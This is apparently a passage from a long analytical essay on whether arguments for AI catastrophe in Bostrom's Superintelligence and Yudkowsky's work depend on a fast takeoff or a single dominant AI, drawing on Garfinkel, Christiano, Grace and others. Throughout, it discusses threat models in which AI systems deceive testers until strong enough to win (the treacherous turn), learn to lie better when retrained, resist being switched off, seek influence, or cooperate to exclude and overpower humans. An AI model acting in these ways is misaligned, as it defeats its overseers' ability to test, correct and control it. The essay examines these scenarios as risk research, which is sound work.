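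He gives two opposite pictures of how widely an explosion would spread, and warns that their features needn't go together:

| | Extremely local | Extremely global |
|---|---|---|
| AI designs | Too different to exchange improvements cheaply | Similar enough to exchange them freely |
| Projects | Few, and secretive | Very many, which earn more by selling ideas than by hiding them |
| Where an AI's improvements come from | Mostly the AI itself | Mostly other AIs and researchers |
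| Inside a large AI | One process with coherent goals | Parts with their own local goals |
| A small lead | Seven days can become unbeatable | Rivals catch up |

Yudkowsky leaned towards the local picture, mostly because he expected very large returns. If a simple trick produced superintelligence within five seconds, nobody else would be likely to find it in that time. He didn't expect anything so extreme, but his conclusion about a single winner depends heavily on his conclusion about returns. With smaller returns, secrecy and the number of projects would matter more. He also thought policy might decide the outcome if the two pictures were about equally likely, for example by giving a careful project better funding than its rivals.

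### One system or many copies?

Yudkowsky used "agency" rather than "agent" to include well-coordinated groups. MIRI made a similar point when the web developer Maciej Cegłowski objected that a lone genius can't do much, because civilisation gets its power by combining many people's intelligence. MIRI replied that a room full of servers would be more like villages of Einsteins than one gigantic Einstein, and that these Einsteins could copy themselves and pass on what they learned almost at once.

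The leading AI needn't be a single program, but its parts do have to work towards the same goals. In a footnote, Yudkowsky responds to the objection that a very large mind would inevitably split into quarrelling parts. He says that people quarrel because of how they evolved, and that the members of an insect colony and the neurons in a brain don't seem to have the same trouble. This is more of an argument for internal unity than Bostrom gives, but it shows only that a large mind *could* stay united.

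### What if there are many superintelligences?

Yudkowsky didn't think people would be safe if the intelligence explosion involved many AIs. He argued that new mental techniques would pass easily between machines but couldn't be installed in a human brain. He compared people in that world to poor countries whose laws keep out foreign investment. An outsider could sneak into North Korea and open a shop, but would make more money elsewhere, so they would do it only out of concern for North Koreans. Similarly, AIs would usually gain more by investing in one another than in humans.

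The AIs might also be able to read each other's source code and check whether a promise would be kept. Nobody can inspect a human in that way, so the AIs could reach reliable agreements that didn't include us. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), Yudkowsky gave the example of twenty superintelligences with different goals, which he expected to cooperate with one another and not with humanity.

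AIs that care about people are an exception. In 2013, Yudkowsky wrote that if one AI in a million were Friendly, a millionth of the universe might be used for things people value, which he considered quite a lot. In a winner-take-all world, the same odds would nearly always leave people with nothing.

The bargaining argument works only if AIs eventually stop depending on people, but this needn't happen quickly. The argument is weaker for the years beforehand, when people still own the factories and enforce the contracts. During those years, AIs might find it safer to keep the existing rules, for the same reason that Bostrom thinks would restrain human conspirators. Yudkowsky gives reasons why AIs would want an agreement, but he says less about why it couldn't suit them to keep one that already included humans.

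### Good, Omohundro, Chalmers, and Muehlhauser and Salamon

The papers these texts build on claim much less. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. In the paragraph that later authors quote, he doesn't say how long this would take. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, describes him as proposing that machines would "quickly" leave us behind, but that word isn't in the paragraph.

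Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) contains an early version of the instrumental convergence thesis. He argues that even a chess-playing robot might resist being switched off unless its makers took care to prevent this. His AIs are unified agents in that each pursues its own goals, but this doesn't require a fast takeoff or a single winner.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argued that AI would lead to AI somewhat more capable than people, and then to AI far beyond them. His argument depends on each increase in intelligence allowing a proportional increase in the intelligence of the next system. He argued that each step would come "soon after" the last, by which he meant within decades. He called this conservative and said that "within years" wouldn't be unreasonable. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon (2012) also used "intelligence explosion" in a weak sense, which requires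 only that a program improve itself until it vastly outperforms people.

| Text | Claim about speed | Claim about a single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | An explosion, with no duration in the famous paragraph | Begins with one machine, but makes no claim about rivals |
| *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* | Sharp jumps are the likeliest outcome | Prepare for the first AI to decide the outcome |
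| Yudkowsky's side in Hanson and Yudkowsky | Self-improvement stalls or explodes | One AI will probably get far ahead |
| Omohundro, 2008 | None | Each AI pursues its own goals, however many there are |
| Chalmers, 2010 | Each step within decades, perhaps years | None needed |
| Muehlhauser and Salamon, 2012 | No duration needed | No single winner needed |
| Yudkowsky, 2013 | Large returns, over seconds to years | One AI or coordinated group is more likely, but many are possible |

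### What Yudkowsky said in 2021

In September 2021, Yudkowsky discussed his position in writing with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk. He was most confident that an AI well above von Neumann's level could improve itself to superintelligence. He thought a less capable AI might also manage it, but the less capable the AI, the less sure he was. He added that AI progress in the 2010s had been faster than suggested by the view he had defended against Hanson.

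Yudkowsky and Tallinn compared AI progress to a slide that leads to the edge of a pit. On the slide, AI gets better because people give it more computing power and training. Past the edge, it improves itself. Yudkowsky was confident about the fall, but said his view didn't strongly constrain how fast the slide would be, so it was compatible with years of visible progress before the edge.

Yudkowsky also thought that people might see nothing unusual before they died. An AI with a 90% chance of defeating humanity could wait until it had a 99.9999% chance, and then kill everyone within seconds. This is a treacherous turn, which doesn't require a jump in ability. He didn't expect a warning to help much either, because Covid had killed about 600,000 Americans by then and, in his view, had changed American institutions very little.

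Yudkowsky disagreed more directly with Christiano in a conversation that included the researchers Ajeya Cotra and Carl Shulman. As historical evidence for Christiano's side, Astral Codex Ten notes that British economic output looks like a smooth exponential curve even across the Industrial Revolution, and that the same is usually true of individual technologies. Yudkowsky's counterexample was the Wright brothers' aeroplane, which flew when earlier machines hadn't. He doubted that anyone could have predicted this from trends in transport. He thought general AI could also arrive suddenly, although he allowed that it might have profitable predecessors.

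Cotra answered that the first flight didn't transform travel, which took decades of investment in better aircraft. On Christiano's view, she explained, AI had already had its first flight and was now in the period of investment. Shulman's objection seems stronger. He accepted that AI could speed up its own development enormously, but said that a huge jump in algorithms at the same moment would be a "separate, additional miracle". Yudkowsky thought that the history of bridges and ships had no bearing on AI, which may be right, but doesn't explain why the speed-up and the jump should coincide. The two sides also struggled to find a bet that would settle the matter, because each thought its own view fitted the existing trends.

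### Does the 2025 book need a fast takeoff?

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Part of their case is that people get only one try. Engineers can learn from testing AIs that are too weak to defeat humanity, but they can't correct a mistake once they have built one that is strong enough.

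Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, objected in her review *More Was Possible* that the argument still depends on a sudden leap, which the authors no longer properly defend. In Yudkowsky's earlier work, the intelligence explosion explained why people would learn so little about strong AIs from studying weak ones. If progress is gradual, people can study AIs almost as capable as the dangerous one, and perhaps get their help. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that the argument doesn't need a fast takeoff. However slowly AI improves, people will at some point face, for the first time, an AI that could overpower them.

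Harms is right that there will be a first time at any speed, if AI eventually becomes that capable, but Collier's objection is about how much people will know when it comes. If the last AI people can safely test is 1% less capable than the first that could defeat them, what they learned from it is more likely to apply than if it had been a hundred times less capable. The authors can reply that even a 1% difference could change an AI's behaviour, because it could now win if it stopped cooperating. That reply relies on the treacherous turn, and without a leap in ability it works only if the earlier AIs had already hidden their goals so well that nobody noticed.

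## Which conclusions need a fast takeoff or a single agent?

To find out whether Bostrom's main conclusion depends on a fast takeoff or a single winner, it helps to write out his argument for catastrophe (pp. 115–129) one step at a time. The academic John Danaher's blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), reconstructs the argument from three theses. Bostrom calls them first-mover advantage, orthogonality and instrumental convergence. He also has to explain why people wouldn't notice the danger in time, and why they couldn't correct their mistake afterwards. With those parts included, the argument runs as follows:

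1. The first superintelligence gets a decisive strategic advantage.
2. It forms a singleton, so its goals determine the future.
3. Unless its makers take special care, those goals have little to do with human welfare. It is easier to build an AI that only wants to calculate the digits of pi than one that wants people to flourish.
4. Nearly any such goal gives the AI reasons to acquire resources without limit and to remove threats. People could be threats, and they are made of usable atoms.
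5. Tests don't reveal the problem, because the AI behaves well until it is strong enough to win. This is the treacherous turn.
6. People can't learn from the failure and try again, because the first failure of this kind is also the last.
7. Humanity dies out, or permanently loses most of what its future could have been.

Adamczewski says that steps 1, 5 and 6 need a discontinuous jump. He also says the book concludes that catastrophe is a likely outcome, which is a little stronger than Bostrom's phrase on page 115, "a plausible default outcome". The reconstruction in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* keeps Bostrom's wording. "Default" means what happens if nobody makes a special effort to prevent it. At the end of the chapter, on page 126, Bostrom makes an even weaker claim, that there is cause for grave concern if some machine intelligence gets a decisive strategic advantage. Showing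 that such an advantage is unlikely would not refute this claim. But catastrophe is a plausible default only if step 1 is at least plausible.

Each step can be tested against two changes. The first is a takeoff that lasts ten years, around the border between moderate and slow on Bostrom's scale. The second is twenty AIs of similar ability existing at the same time. Either could happen without the other, since a ten-year takeoff could have one winner, and twenty laboratories could all finish a fast takeoff in the same week.

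### Getting far enough ahead

If there are twenty comparable AIs, step 1 is false. A ten-year takeoff only makes step 1 less likely, because the leader can still get far ahead if most of the growth comes at the end.

AI Impacts takes the stricter view that such an advantage arguably requires a large discontinuity, and it also asked whether human-level AI is likely to bring one. Large discontinuities are rare in other technologies, so its researchers examined eleven arguments that AI would be an exception, and found none convincing. One argument was that once someone has built one human-level AI, they can run thousands of copies. The same is true of an audio player, but each new copy only replaces a slightly worse player that people already had.

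The intelligence explosion is one of two arguments, out of the eleven, that help a defender of step 1 more than AI Impacts allows. AI Impacts grants that an explosion wouldn't strictly be a discontinuity, because each improvement would come only a little faster than the last. An AI could therefore get a decisive lead through smooth but steep progress. AI Impacts answers that feedback loops are common and very rarely come to dominate the world. That is a good reason to doubt that the explosion will happen, but it doesn't show that a decisive lead requires a discontinuity.

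The other argument is that gradual progress might suddenly produce the ability to take over the world, just as boats can improve gradually until one is able to reach the next island. AI Impacts replies that if crossing a threshold is very valuable, people will spend more and more to cross it, until the extra cost uses up much of the gain. That may be true, but whoever spends the money still crosses first. AI Impacts' own example is nuclear weapons, which were a jump in explosive power for their weight but not obviously in value for money. The United States was still the only country that had them for four years.

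Kokotajlo argues in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that a single project could gain such an advantage without a fast takeoff. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that Christiano is right and that AI will resemble the Industrial Revolution, only ten to a hundred times faster. He still gives at least a 30% chance that one project will be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage. He reasons by analogy with history. If progress is thirty times faster, a one-year lead is equivalent to a thirty-year lead at the old pace, and a navy from 1890 would easily have beaten one from 1860.

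This works only if rivals still need about a year to catch up. If spies, job changes and published papers also spread ideas thirty times faster, the lead shrinks to twelve days, which is equivalent to one year at the old pace. Bostrom makes both points on page 177, where he discusses a second technological leap after a takeoff that several powers have survived. He says that a lead of only a few days could be decisive if research runs thousands of times faster, but that the effect disappears if technology spreads faster to the same degree. So the book contains an argument for a single winner that doesn't need a fast initial takeoff, though Bostrom doesn't use it to support step 1.

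A 30% chance falls short of the "likely" that Bostrom uses on page 104. It is enough for "plausible".

Step 2 adds very little to this, because an AI that can dominate the world can do so whether it took ten days or ten years to become that capable.

### What the AIs want

Steps 3 and 4 include no assumption about takeoff speed. An AI whose only goal is to calculate pi has the same use for the world's resources after a slow takeoff as after a fast one.

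Ten years would give people more chances to notice a bad goal. Garfinkel points out that an AI's goals and abilities take shape together during training. If someone trained a cleaning robot purely to minimise dust, they would see the mistake before the robot had learned to work a door handle, and long before it could take over the world. This is a good answer to the scenario in which engineers build a very capable AI and then give it a silly goal, but it doesn't help with a bad goal that looks fine while the system is weak.

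With twenty AIs, it matters how many of them have to be bad. Suppose, to invent a number, that each AI has a 50% chance of having dangerous goals, independently of the others. With a single winner, the chance of a bad result is 50%. With twenty AIs:

- the chance that at least one is dangerous is 99.9999%
- the chance that most of them are is about 41%
- the chance that all of them are is about one in a million

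Twenty AIs are far worse than one if a single hostile AI can kill everyone, for example with an engineered disease, but slightly better than one if the safe AIs can restrain the others as long as they are not outnumbered. It is also doubtful that each AI's safety is independent of the others', because laboratories that copy one another's training methods will tend to copy one another's mistakes. In the extreme case, all twenty AIs are safe or all twenty are dangerous, and the chance of a good outcome is 50%, the same as with one AI.

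Bostrom says that step 4 is less certain when there are rivals. On page 114 he writes that an AI competing with others of similar power may have no unclaimed resources left to seize. He adds that strategic considerations nobody fully understands could importantly qualify what he has said about resources and threats. An AI with nineteen rivals might do better by trading than by fighting, or it might grab whatever it can before the others do. The argument on page 116 is about an AI with no rivals, so it doesn't depend on which of these would happen.

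### Would there be failed deceptions first?

The objection to step 5 is that, if progress is gradual, people will catch weak AIs trying to deceive them. How likely that is depends partly on how many such AIs there are. Suppose each has a 5% chance (also an invented number) of attempting a deception that people detect. If progress jumps and only one such AI ever exists, the chance of a warning is 5%. If gradual progress produces twenty, the chance of at least one warning is 64%, and with a hundred it is over 99%.

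Yet in Bostrom's own story AI improves over years and decades, and he doesn't explain why nobody catches an AI lying in that time. An AI might be bad at lying but good at judging when a lie would fail, and so never try. Or it might have nothing to hide until quite late, like the AI that makes its sponsor happy by honest means until it thinks of implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain. But then slightly weaker AIs would probably find cruder shortcuts first, such as flattering the sponsor or inventing good news, and people would notice some of these.

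A more worrying possibility is that people get the warnings and respond in a way that hides the fault from them. If a team retrains an AI whenever it catches it lying, the AI can satisfy the team either by becoming honest or by lying better. Suppose that 20 out of 100 AIs are deceptive, and that tests catch 15 of them. The team scraps those 15 and keeps 85, of which 5 are deceptive. The share of deceptive AIs has fallen from 20% to about 6%, but the five that remain are the ones the tests can't catch, and they now have excellent records. Something like this may happen on page 118 of the book, where the researchers make "some further adjustments" to their AI that Bostrom doesn't specify. Its test results then could not be better, and they release it.

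Garfinkel thinks that for AI to cause a catastrophe, training methods that look promising would have to produce murderous AIs, and nobody could notice until one of those AIs was capable of mass murder. He doubts both conditions would hold. If progress is gradual, he expects countless training runs over several years, in many kinds of systems, with some failed or harmless attempts at deception early on. He says this argument depends closely on his view that progress will be continuous, and that the risk would presumably be higher if it weren't.

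The treacherous turn doesn't need a single winner. A separately published excerpt from Bostrom's book defines it without the words "forms a singleton", and the definition still makes sense, since an AI could betray its owners and end up with only part of the world. Having rivals changes when an AI would strike. With no competitors, it can wait until it is certain to win. If it is one of twenty, another could move first, so it might act despite a poor chance of success. Some of these attempts would fail and people would learn from them, unless the AIs waited for one another and acted together.

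### Could people learn from mistakes?

Bostrom concludes that a control method has to work in the first system that becomes superintelligent, because an AI that can plan will behave well during a trial (p. 129). He also defines a "malignant" failure as one that leaves no chance to try again, so there can be at most one (p. 120).

By that definition, trial and error can never fix a malignant failure, however slow the takeoff. People can learn only from the smaller failures that come first. There may be none during a fast takeoff, but there could be thousands during a ten-year one. In that case, step 6 holds only if people learn the wrong lessons from those failures or don't act on what they learn.

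A summary posted under Adamczewski's piece suggests that people might not act even when a fault is obvious in a weak AI, because the fault may be hard to fix and the AI may be useful enough that people keep using it. For example, a company whose sales AI sometimes misleads customers may decide that it is "aligned enough". The summary's writer expects people to cope in the end, but mostly out of a general faith in humanity, and would like to see an explanation of how they would do it.

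The commenter who imagined decades of worsening accidents thought that some countries might ban the research while others sped it up, believing that smarter AI would be safer. The commenter was confident that a 200-year takeoff would be slow enough, and less confident the shorter the takeoff was. This seems a sensible way to think about step 6. Extra time helps by an unknown amount, and there is no particular duration at which trial and error starts to work.

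If there are twenty comparable AIs, one failure needn't be final, because the other nineteen might help contain it. But any of the twenty could fail, and people have to keep all of them under control for as long as they exist. Garfinkel doesn't regard spreading power among many AIs as a major benefit in itself, since most of them would still need to be safe.

### How much depends on the fast case?

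A few invented numbers show how much of the argument a critic removes by ruling out a fast takeoff:

| Takeoff | Probability | Chance of a single winner | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Moderate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Slow | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.54 |

Someone with these beliefs puts the chance of a single winner at 54%, but only half of that comes from fast takeoffs. If a critic persuades them that a fast takeoff is impossible, and they divide its 0.3 probability between the other two speeds in proportion to how likely they thought each was, the chance of a single winner falls to 39%. If the critic also persuades them that a moderate takeoff has only a 10% chance of producing a single winner, the overall chance falls to 10%. For them, the argument about moderate takeoffs is therefore at least as important as the argument about fast ones, although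 critics have written much more about fast ones.

The chance of catastrophe also depends on what happens if nobody wins. Suppose that a single winner brings a 50% chance of catastrophe. Ruling out a fast takeoff then has these effects:

| Chance of catastrophe with no single winner | Overall chance before | Overall chance after |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27% | 19% |
| 5% | 29% | 22% |
| 30% | 41% | 38% |

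In the last row, giving up the fast takeoff makes hardly any difference. (The table assumes that a slower takeoff doesn't make either kind of world safer. If it gives people more warnings, as Garfinkel expects, the overall chance falls further.)

### Catastrophe without a single winner

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) needs neither a fast takeoff nor a single winner. In the first of its two parts, people get very good at training AIs to do whatever they can measure. A police force can measure reported crimes more easily than actual crimes, so its AI may learn to discourage people from reporting crimes. Companies, governments and voters come to rely on systems like this, which each appear to be doing well. People gradually lose the ability to understand the world or steer it towards what they really want, without any AI seizing power.

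In the second part, some AIs learn to seek influence because this helped them perform well in training. They cooperate as long as cooperating helps them gain influence. Then a war, a cyberattack or some other shock causes many of them to fail at about the same time, and society depends on them too much to recover. This is a treacherous turn by many AIs, none of which needs a decisive strategic advantage of its own. Christiano thinks fast progress makes both problems worse, but he worries about them even if people have several years.

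The obvious objection is that people could correct these faults while the AIs were still weak. Christiano's answer is mostly about incentives, since people who stop using a profitable AI lose out to those who keep using it. That is believable for one company, but less so for a government facing a fault everyone can see. The first part also leads to a less definite outcome than Bostrom's argument. A world where people have lost much of their influence might still be a decent place to live, and it isn't obvious that the loss would be permanent.

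Kaj Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018) changes step 1. It argues that an AI is a catastrophic risk once it has a *major strategic advantage*, which is enough to do serious damage to human society, even if it can't take over the world. An AI that could design a pandemic or shut down the electricity supply of several continents might have such an advantage long before it could defeat every army. Sotala then lists several ways AIs could reach that point, and calls them "disjunctive" because only one has to happen. A single AI might improve rapidly, many AIs might gain power collectively, or people might hand over control a little at a time.

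Five independent routes, each with an invented probability of 5%, would give a 23% chance that at least one happens. But Sotala's routes aren't independent, because nearly all of them need AIs with harmful goals. If people learn to prevent those, most of the routes close at once. Adding enough routes to a list can also make almost anything look likely. And because Sotala requires less of the AI, his conclusion is weaker. Humanity could recover from a catastrophe that kills a hundred million people, so getting from there to step 7 takes further argument.

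Later versions of the general argument often start from many AIs. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, sets out the argument as she had often heard it, then criticises it. In her version, most superhuman AIs have bad goals, and together they take control of the future from people. They might do this rapidly, or they might gradually accumulate power because they are better at getting it. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, also treat the worry that AIs will seek power as separate from the hypothesis that human-level AI will lead to rapid further progress. They say that AIs could gain power by being vastly more capable than people, by being very numerous and cooperating, or because people hand it to them, as when an army lets AI control its drones. Only the first requires AI to far exceed human ability. They also expect competing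 companies and competing governments to give safety less attention, which is a reason to think that many projects could be more dangerous than one.

One of Grace's objections is especially relevant to worlds like these. An AI might act like someone trying to make Walmart profitable, who plans and forecasts but never considers manipulating everyone's brains with nanotechnology to increase sales. It would have a goal in the everyday sense without trying to control everything that affects it. If most AIs are like this, step 4 fails for most of them, and the few exceptions have to operate in an economy full of capable systems that don't share their ambitions. With a single winner, all that matters is whether that AI is an exception.

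Garfinkel concedes that several badly aligned AIs would be an existential risk, so the risk doesn't depend on a single winner. But he doubts that people would get that far without noticing, so his concession doesn't establish steps 5 and 6 for the defender. Yudkowsky argues that many superintelligences would make agreements that leave people out, but that doesn't establish those steps either.

### Do the later chapters need one winner?

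In Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2014), the investor and blogger Peter McCluskey wrote that it wasn't clear to him how much of the later part of *Superintelligence* depends on one AI winning. Bostrom seemed to doubt that people could do much about the risks from several superhuman AIs. McCluskey found this strange, since giving AIs good values seemed almost as desirable to him if there were many of them. He also wanted to know how people could bargain for a place to live among many unfriendly AIs, and whether they could influence how several AIs merged into a singleton.

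McCluskey thought he and Bostrom disagreed about the chance of a single winner almost entirely because they disagreed about takeoff speed. He took Bostrom to give an implausibly high probability to a takeoff lasting days, although Bostrom doesn't state a probability. A commenter whom McCluskey addresses as Paul replied that most of the problems in the book remain when there are many AIs, and that he believed Bostrom agreed. Paul considered a singleton not very likely, but had little trouble finding common ground with Bostrom on many of the issues.

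The commenter seems to be right about most of the methods in the control chapter. Twenty laboratories could each use nearly all of them on their own AIs, and one method, placing an AI among others of similar power, requires several AIs. Whether there is a single winner matters more for how well the methods have to work than for whether they can be used. If one AI will decide the whole future, its makers have to get its values exactly right, so Bostrom spends a chapter on how to choose them (pp. 209–227). A mistake in one of twenty AIs that share the future would affect perhaps a twentieth of it, provided that the others can defend their shares.

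### What kind of bad outcome is a multipolar one?

Bostrom's chapter on worlds with many AIs partly supports his argument by describing another route to catastrophe. But it also describes outcomes that are unpleasant for people without being catastrophes, and at least one that might be quite good.

In the good case, people own property and the law protects it. Machines may still earn higher returns than people, which would shrink the human share of the economy towards nothing, but people could get richer even so. Suppose that people and machines start with equal wealth, that machine wealth doubles every year, and that human wealth grows by 50% a year. After ten years people own about 5% of everything, but they are 58 times richer. Bostrom says that human wealth could grow in this way even if people completely failed to solve the control problem (p. 166), although the same failure would probably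 kill everyone in the single-winner case.

Bostrom then considers what happens if the law doesn't protect people's property well enough. More efficient machines might take it from them, and because machines act so much faster, people could lose everything almost at once (p. 166). This second route to catastrophe would involve no singleton and no single set of goals. It replaces steps 1 and 2 with the claim that many AIs together could expropriate people and would find it worthwhile. Bostrom says this might happen, but gives much less argument for it than for the single-winner case.

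Competition might also eliminate consciousness, leaving an advanced economy with nobody to benefit from it. If this were permanent, it would meet Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe, which includes the loss of a desirable future as well as extinction. But this outcome doesn't require steps 3 to 5, because no AI has to deceive anyone or have harmful goals. Giving each AI good goals wouldn't be enough to prevent it if competition kept rewarding the AIs that gave those goals up.

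Finally, one power might get ahead later and form a singleton. If it is an AI with bad goals, steps 1 to 4 apply again after a delay. But people would by then have years of experience with superintelligent systems, and perhaps some of those systems on their side, so steps 5 and 6 would need a new argument, which Bostrom doesn't give in this chapter.

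## What did readers take from the texts?

At least some readers came away from *Superintelligence* with a simpler picture than Bostrom gives. The blogger Tim Urban, who introduced a wide audience to the subject, wrote that Bostrom thinks a fast takeoff is the most likely kind, but Bostrom doesn't say that in the book. It is much harder to show that AI safety researchers made the same mistake. People who were there give conflicting accounts of the period, and a survey of researchers about a scenario named after the book took place only in 2020, after most of the reappraisals.

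### Conflicting memories

In the question session after his interview, Garfinkel recalled that people had expected human-level AI to arrive suddenly and had thought the risk was very high. He also recalled them wondering whether to encourage anyone to start a PhD in machine learning, since it might be too late by the time they graduated. Even if his memory was exaggerated, he was "pretty confident" that people had, on average, come to think discontinuous progress less likely over the previous three years.

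Max Daniel, another researcher in the same circles, disputed this on the EA Forum. When he began talking to researchers about AI risk in mid-2016, MIRI held one view and Christiano another, and he didn't get the impression that any view was particularly prominent. By the summer of 2017 he often heard, sometimes from staff at key organisations, that the "Bostrom/Yudkowsky model of AI risk" had been replaced. He didn't recall rapid takeoff or sudden emergence being particularly common views at an AI strategy event the following winter, which he thought Garfinkel had also attended.

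These memories conflict less than they seem to. The people in Daniel's account said that something had replaced a model they named after Bostrom and Yudkowsky, so they must have thought there had been such a model. This gives some support to the claim that a picture under those two names had once been influential. Daniel differs from Garfinkel mainly in dating its decline to before Christiano's 2018 post. He doesn't say what was in the model. It may have meant a fast takeoff by a single AI to some people, and an AI with an explicitly programmed goal to others.

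They also disagree about whether anyone changed their mind. Daniel thought that most people with a considered view in 2017 still held it, and that newcomers tended to agree more with Christiano. The average view could still have shifted. For example, if ten out of twenty researchers expect a sudden jump, and thirty more join them, three of whom expect one, the share falls from 50% to 26% without anyone changing their mind.

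Rohin Shah, whose memories were closer to Garfinkel's, wondered whether the difference was partly between the San Francisco Bay Area and Europe. If so, neither account describes the whole community. All three were also recalling conversations from several years earlier, and Garfinkel had just given people the term "sudden emergence" for the view they were trying to remember.

Even if most people did expect a sudden jump, they may not have got the idea from a book. Daniel recalled people poring over brief, cryptic remarks that an acquaintance had heard attributed to some authority. For a while, the people around him talked a lot about the news that "people at OpenAI had short timelines", without knowing which people or how short. Garfinkel thought that members of the community had deferred to one another too much and often underestimated how uncertain and how optimistic its prominent members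 were. A cautious author can get a reputation for certainty this way. So these recollections are decent evidence that people associated some distinctive view with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, but weak evidence that anyone learned it by reading them.

### What Tim Urban told his readers

Published accounts are easier to check because anyone can compare them with the book. Urban (2015) wrote a two-part essay about AI on his blog, Wait But Why. In *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence*, Muehlhauser (2015) thought it was probably among the most-read introductions to the subject since a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil about a decade earlier.

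Urban recommends *Superintelligence* as the most rigorous and thorough look at the dangers of AI. He reports Bostrom's three takeoff durations correctly, but then says that Bostrom believes "a fast takeoff is the most likely scenario". In the book, Bostrom doesn't choose between fast and moderate. Urban may have taken this claim from another source, since he also cites an interview with Bostrom. Most of his readers would have had no reason to doubt it.

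He simplifies the book in other ways too:

| | Bostrom in *Superintelligence* | Wait But Why |
|---|---|---|
| Likeliest takeoff | Fast or moderate | Fast |
| Forms of superintelligence | Speed, collective and quality | Speed and quality |
| Ways a system could work | Oracle, genie, sovereign or tool | Oracle, genie or sovereign |
| What a singleton is | Any single authority at the top, such as a world government | An AI that can rule the world at its whim forever |

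Apart from the change to speed, everything Urban drops here is an alternative to a single AI with its own goals. He was condensing a long book for a general audience and may have left these alternatives out because they are harder to picture. But someone who knew the book only through these passages would not know that Bostrom had discussed them.

Urban's essay contains some evidence against a fast takeoff. It reports a survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom in which the median AI expert gave a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level AI and a 75% chance within thirty years. Urban guesses from these figures that the median expert would have given even odds to a transition of about twenty years, which is a slow takeoff on Bostrom's scale.

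But Urban also tells a story about an AI called Turry. A fifteen-person company builds Turry to practise writing a friendly note by hand. The engineers connect it to the internet for an hour because they believe it is still far below human level. A month later everybody on Earth dies within a day, and Turry eventually covers the planet in stacks of notes. Urban says Turry went through a fast takeoff. The story also fits Garfinkel's brain-in-a-box scenario better than most of Bostrom's writing, because a small project produces one extremely capable AI in a world that AI has barely changed. Readers are probably more likely to remember Turry than an estimate of twenty years.

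Other people passed on Urban's picture of AI. The blogger Jason Kottke's *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention* (2015) quoted Urban's description of an AI that improves itself from the level of a village idiot to Einstein's, and then makes larger and larger leaps. Guan's *Wait But Why* (2015), written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, recommended Urban's essays as "a perfect primer for the layperson". BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI, later recorded an audio version of the first part, *The AI Revolution*, in a series of readings from its courses.

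Muehlhauser, who was then at MIRI, corrected many details. Urban had written that many thinkers in the field expected AI to move very quickly from human level to superintelligence. Muehlhauser replied that this was true but "still a minority position", and pointed to the survey by Müller and Bostrom. It was a minority position among the AI experts they surveyed, but it could still have been common among people who worried about AI. Urban had also imagined an AI becoming 170,000 times as intelligent as a person within ninety minutes, and Muehlhauser objected that learning sometimes requires waiting for slow processes in the world. He didn't correct the sentence about Bostrom and fast takeoff, though he may have missed it or thought it was close enough.

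Urban's essays are therefore strong evidence that an attentive writer attributed a bolder view of takeoff speed to Bostrom than his book contains. A great many people had the chance to read the essays, but that doesn't show what they believed afterwards, since someone could enjoy the story of Turry and still find a twenty-year takeoff more plausible. Most of Urban's readers presumably never worked on AI safety, so their beliefs wouldn't tell us much about the community that Garfinkel and Daniel were trying to remember.

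### Introductions for effective altruists

Effective altruist organisations published introductions that made weaker claims. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, announced an early profile of the problem in *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* (2016). The announcement begins by saying that many experts see a significant chance of AI surpassing human abilities this century, and that this could lead to "catastrophic accidents or misuse". It refers to superintelligent machines in the plural, and its argument doesn't depend on a fast takeoff.

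Robert Wiblin, who wrote a profile of the problem for the same organisation, consulted Bostrom and Jaan Tallinn. Among other things, he recommended research into how governments should incorporate intelligent machines into society safely. That would be a slightly odd priority for someone sure that the first such machine would take over within days, although they might want governments to have a plan ready.

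Effective Altruism Concepts' *Existential risks from artificial intelligence* is closer to what critics describe. It says that a machine intelligence might use its intellectual superiority to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and would then be an existential risk if its behaviour were incompatible with human well-being. This is a short version of chapter 8 of Bostrom's book, which the entry lists as further reading. It describes a single AI getting far ahead, but the argument works equally well whether that takes a week or fifteen years.

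So a newcomer who relied on these introductions could easily have picked up the idea of one dominant AI, but would have been less likely to come away thinking it would become dominant within days. This is modest evidence against the claim that the whole community taught newcomers to expect a fast takeoff. But 80,000 Hours and the others were explaining why people should work on the problem, and they had good reason to leave out contentious claims their case didn't need, so they may have expected a fast takeoff without saying so.

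### How reviewers and readers remembered the book

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, reviewed the book critically in October 2014. *Comments on Ernest Davis's comments on Bostrom's Superintelligence*, a reply from an effective altruist, quotes his summary of Bostrom's view that AI will go from human level to something immensely greater "probably within a few years, quite possibly within hours or minutes". This is a better account of the chapter on takeoff than Urban's, because it covers both the moderate and the fast case and uses "probably" only for the range that includes both.

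The reply calls this a good summary that may slightly overstate the probabilities. Davis had objected that Bostrom treats intelligence as a single quantity, and that his case for rapid progress is weaker without this simplification. The reply points out that Bostrom rejects any such scale elsewhere in the book, where he says we could infer nothing about what an AI could do from an IQ of 6,455. But it concedes that the chapter on takeoff would have been stronger if Bostrom had considered several kinds of ability, each with its own recalcitrance.

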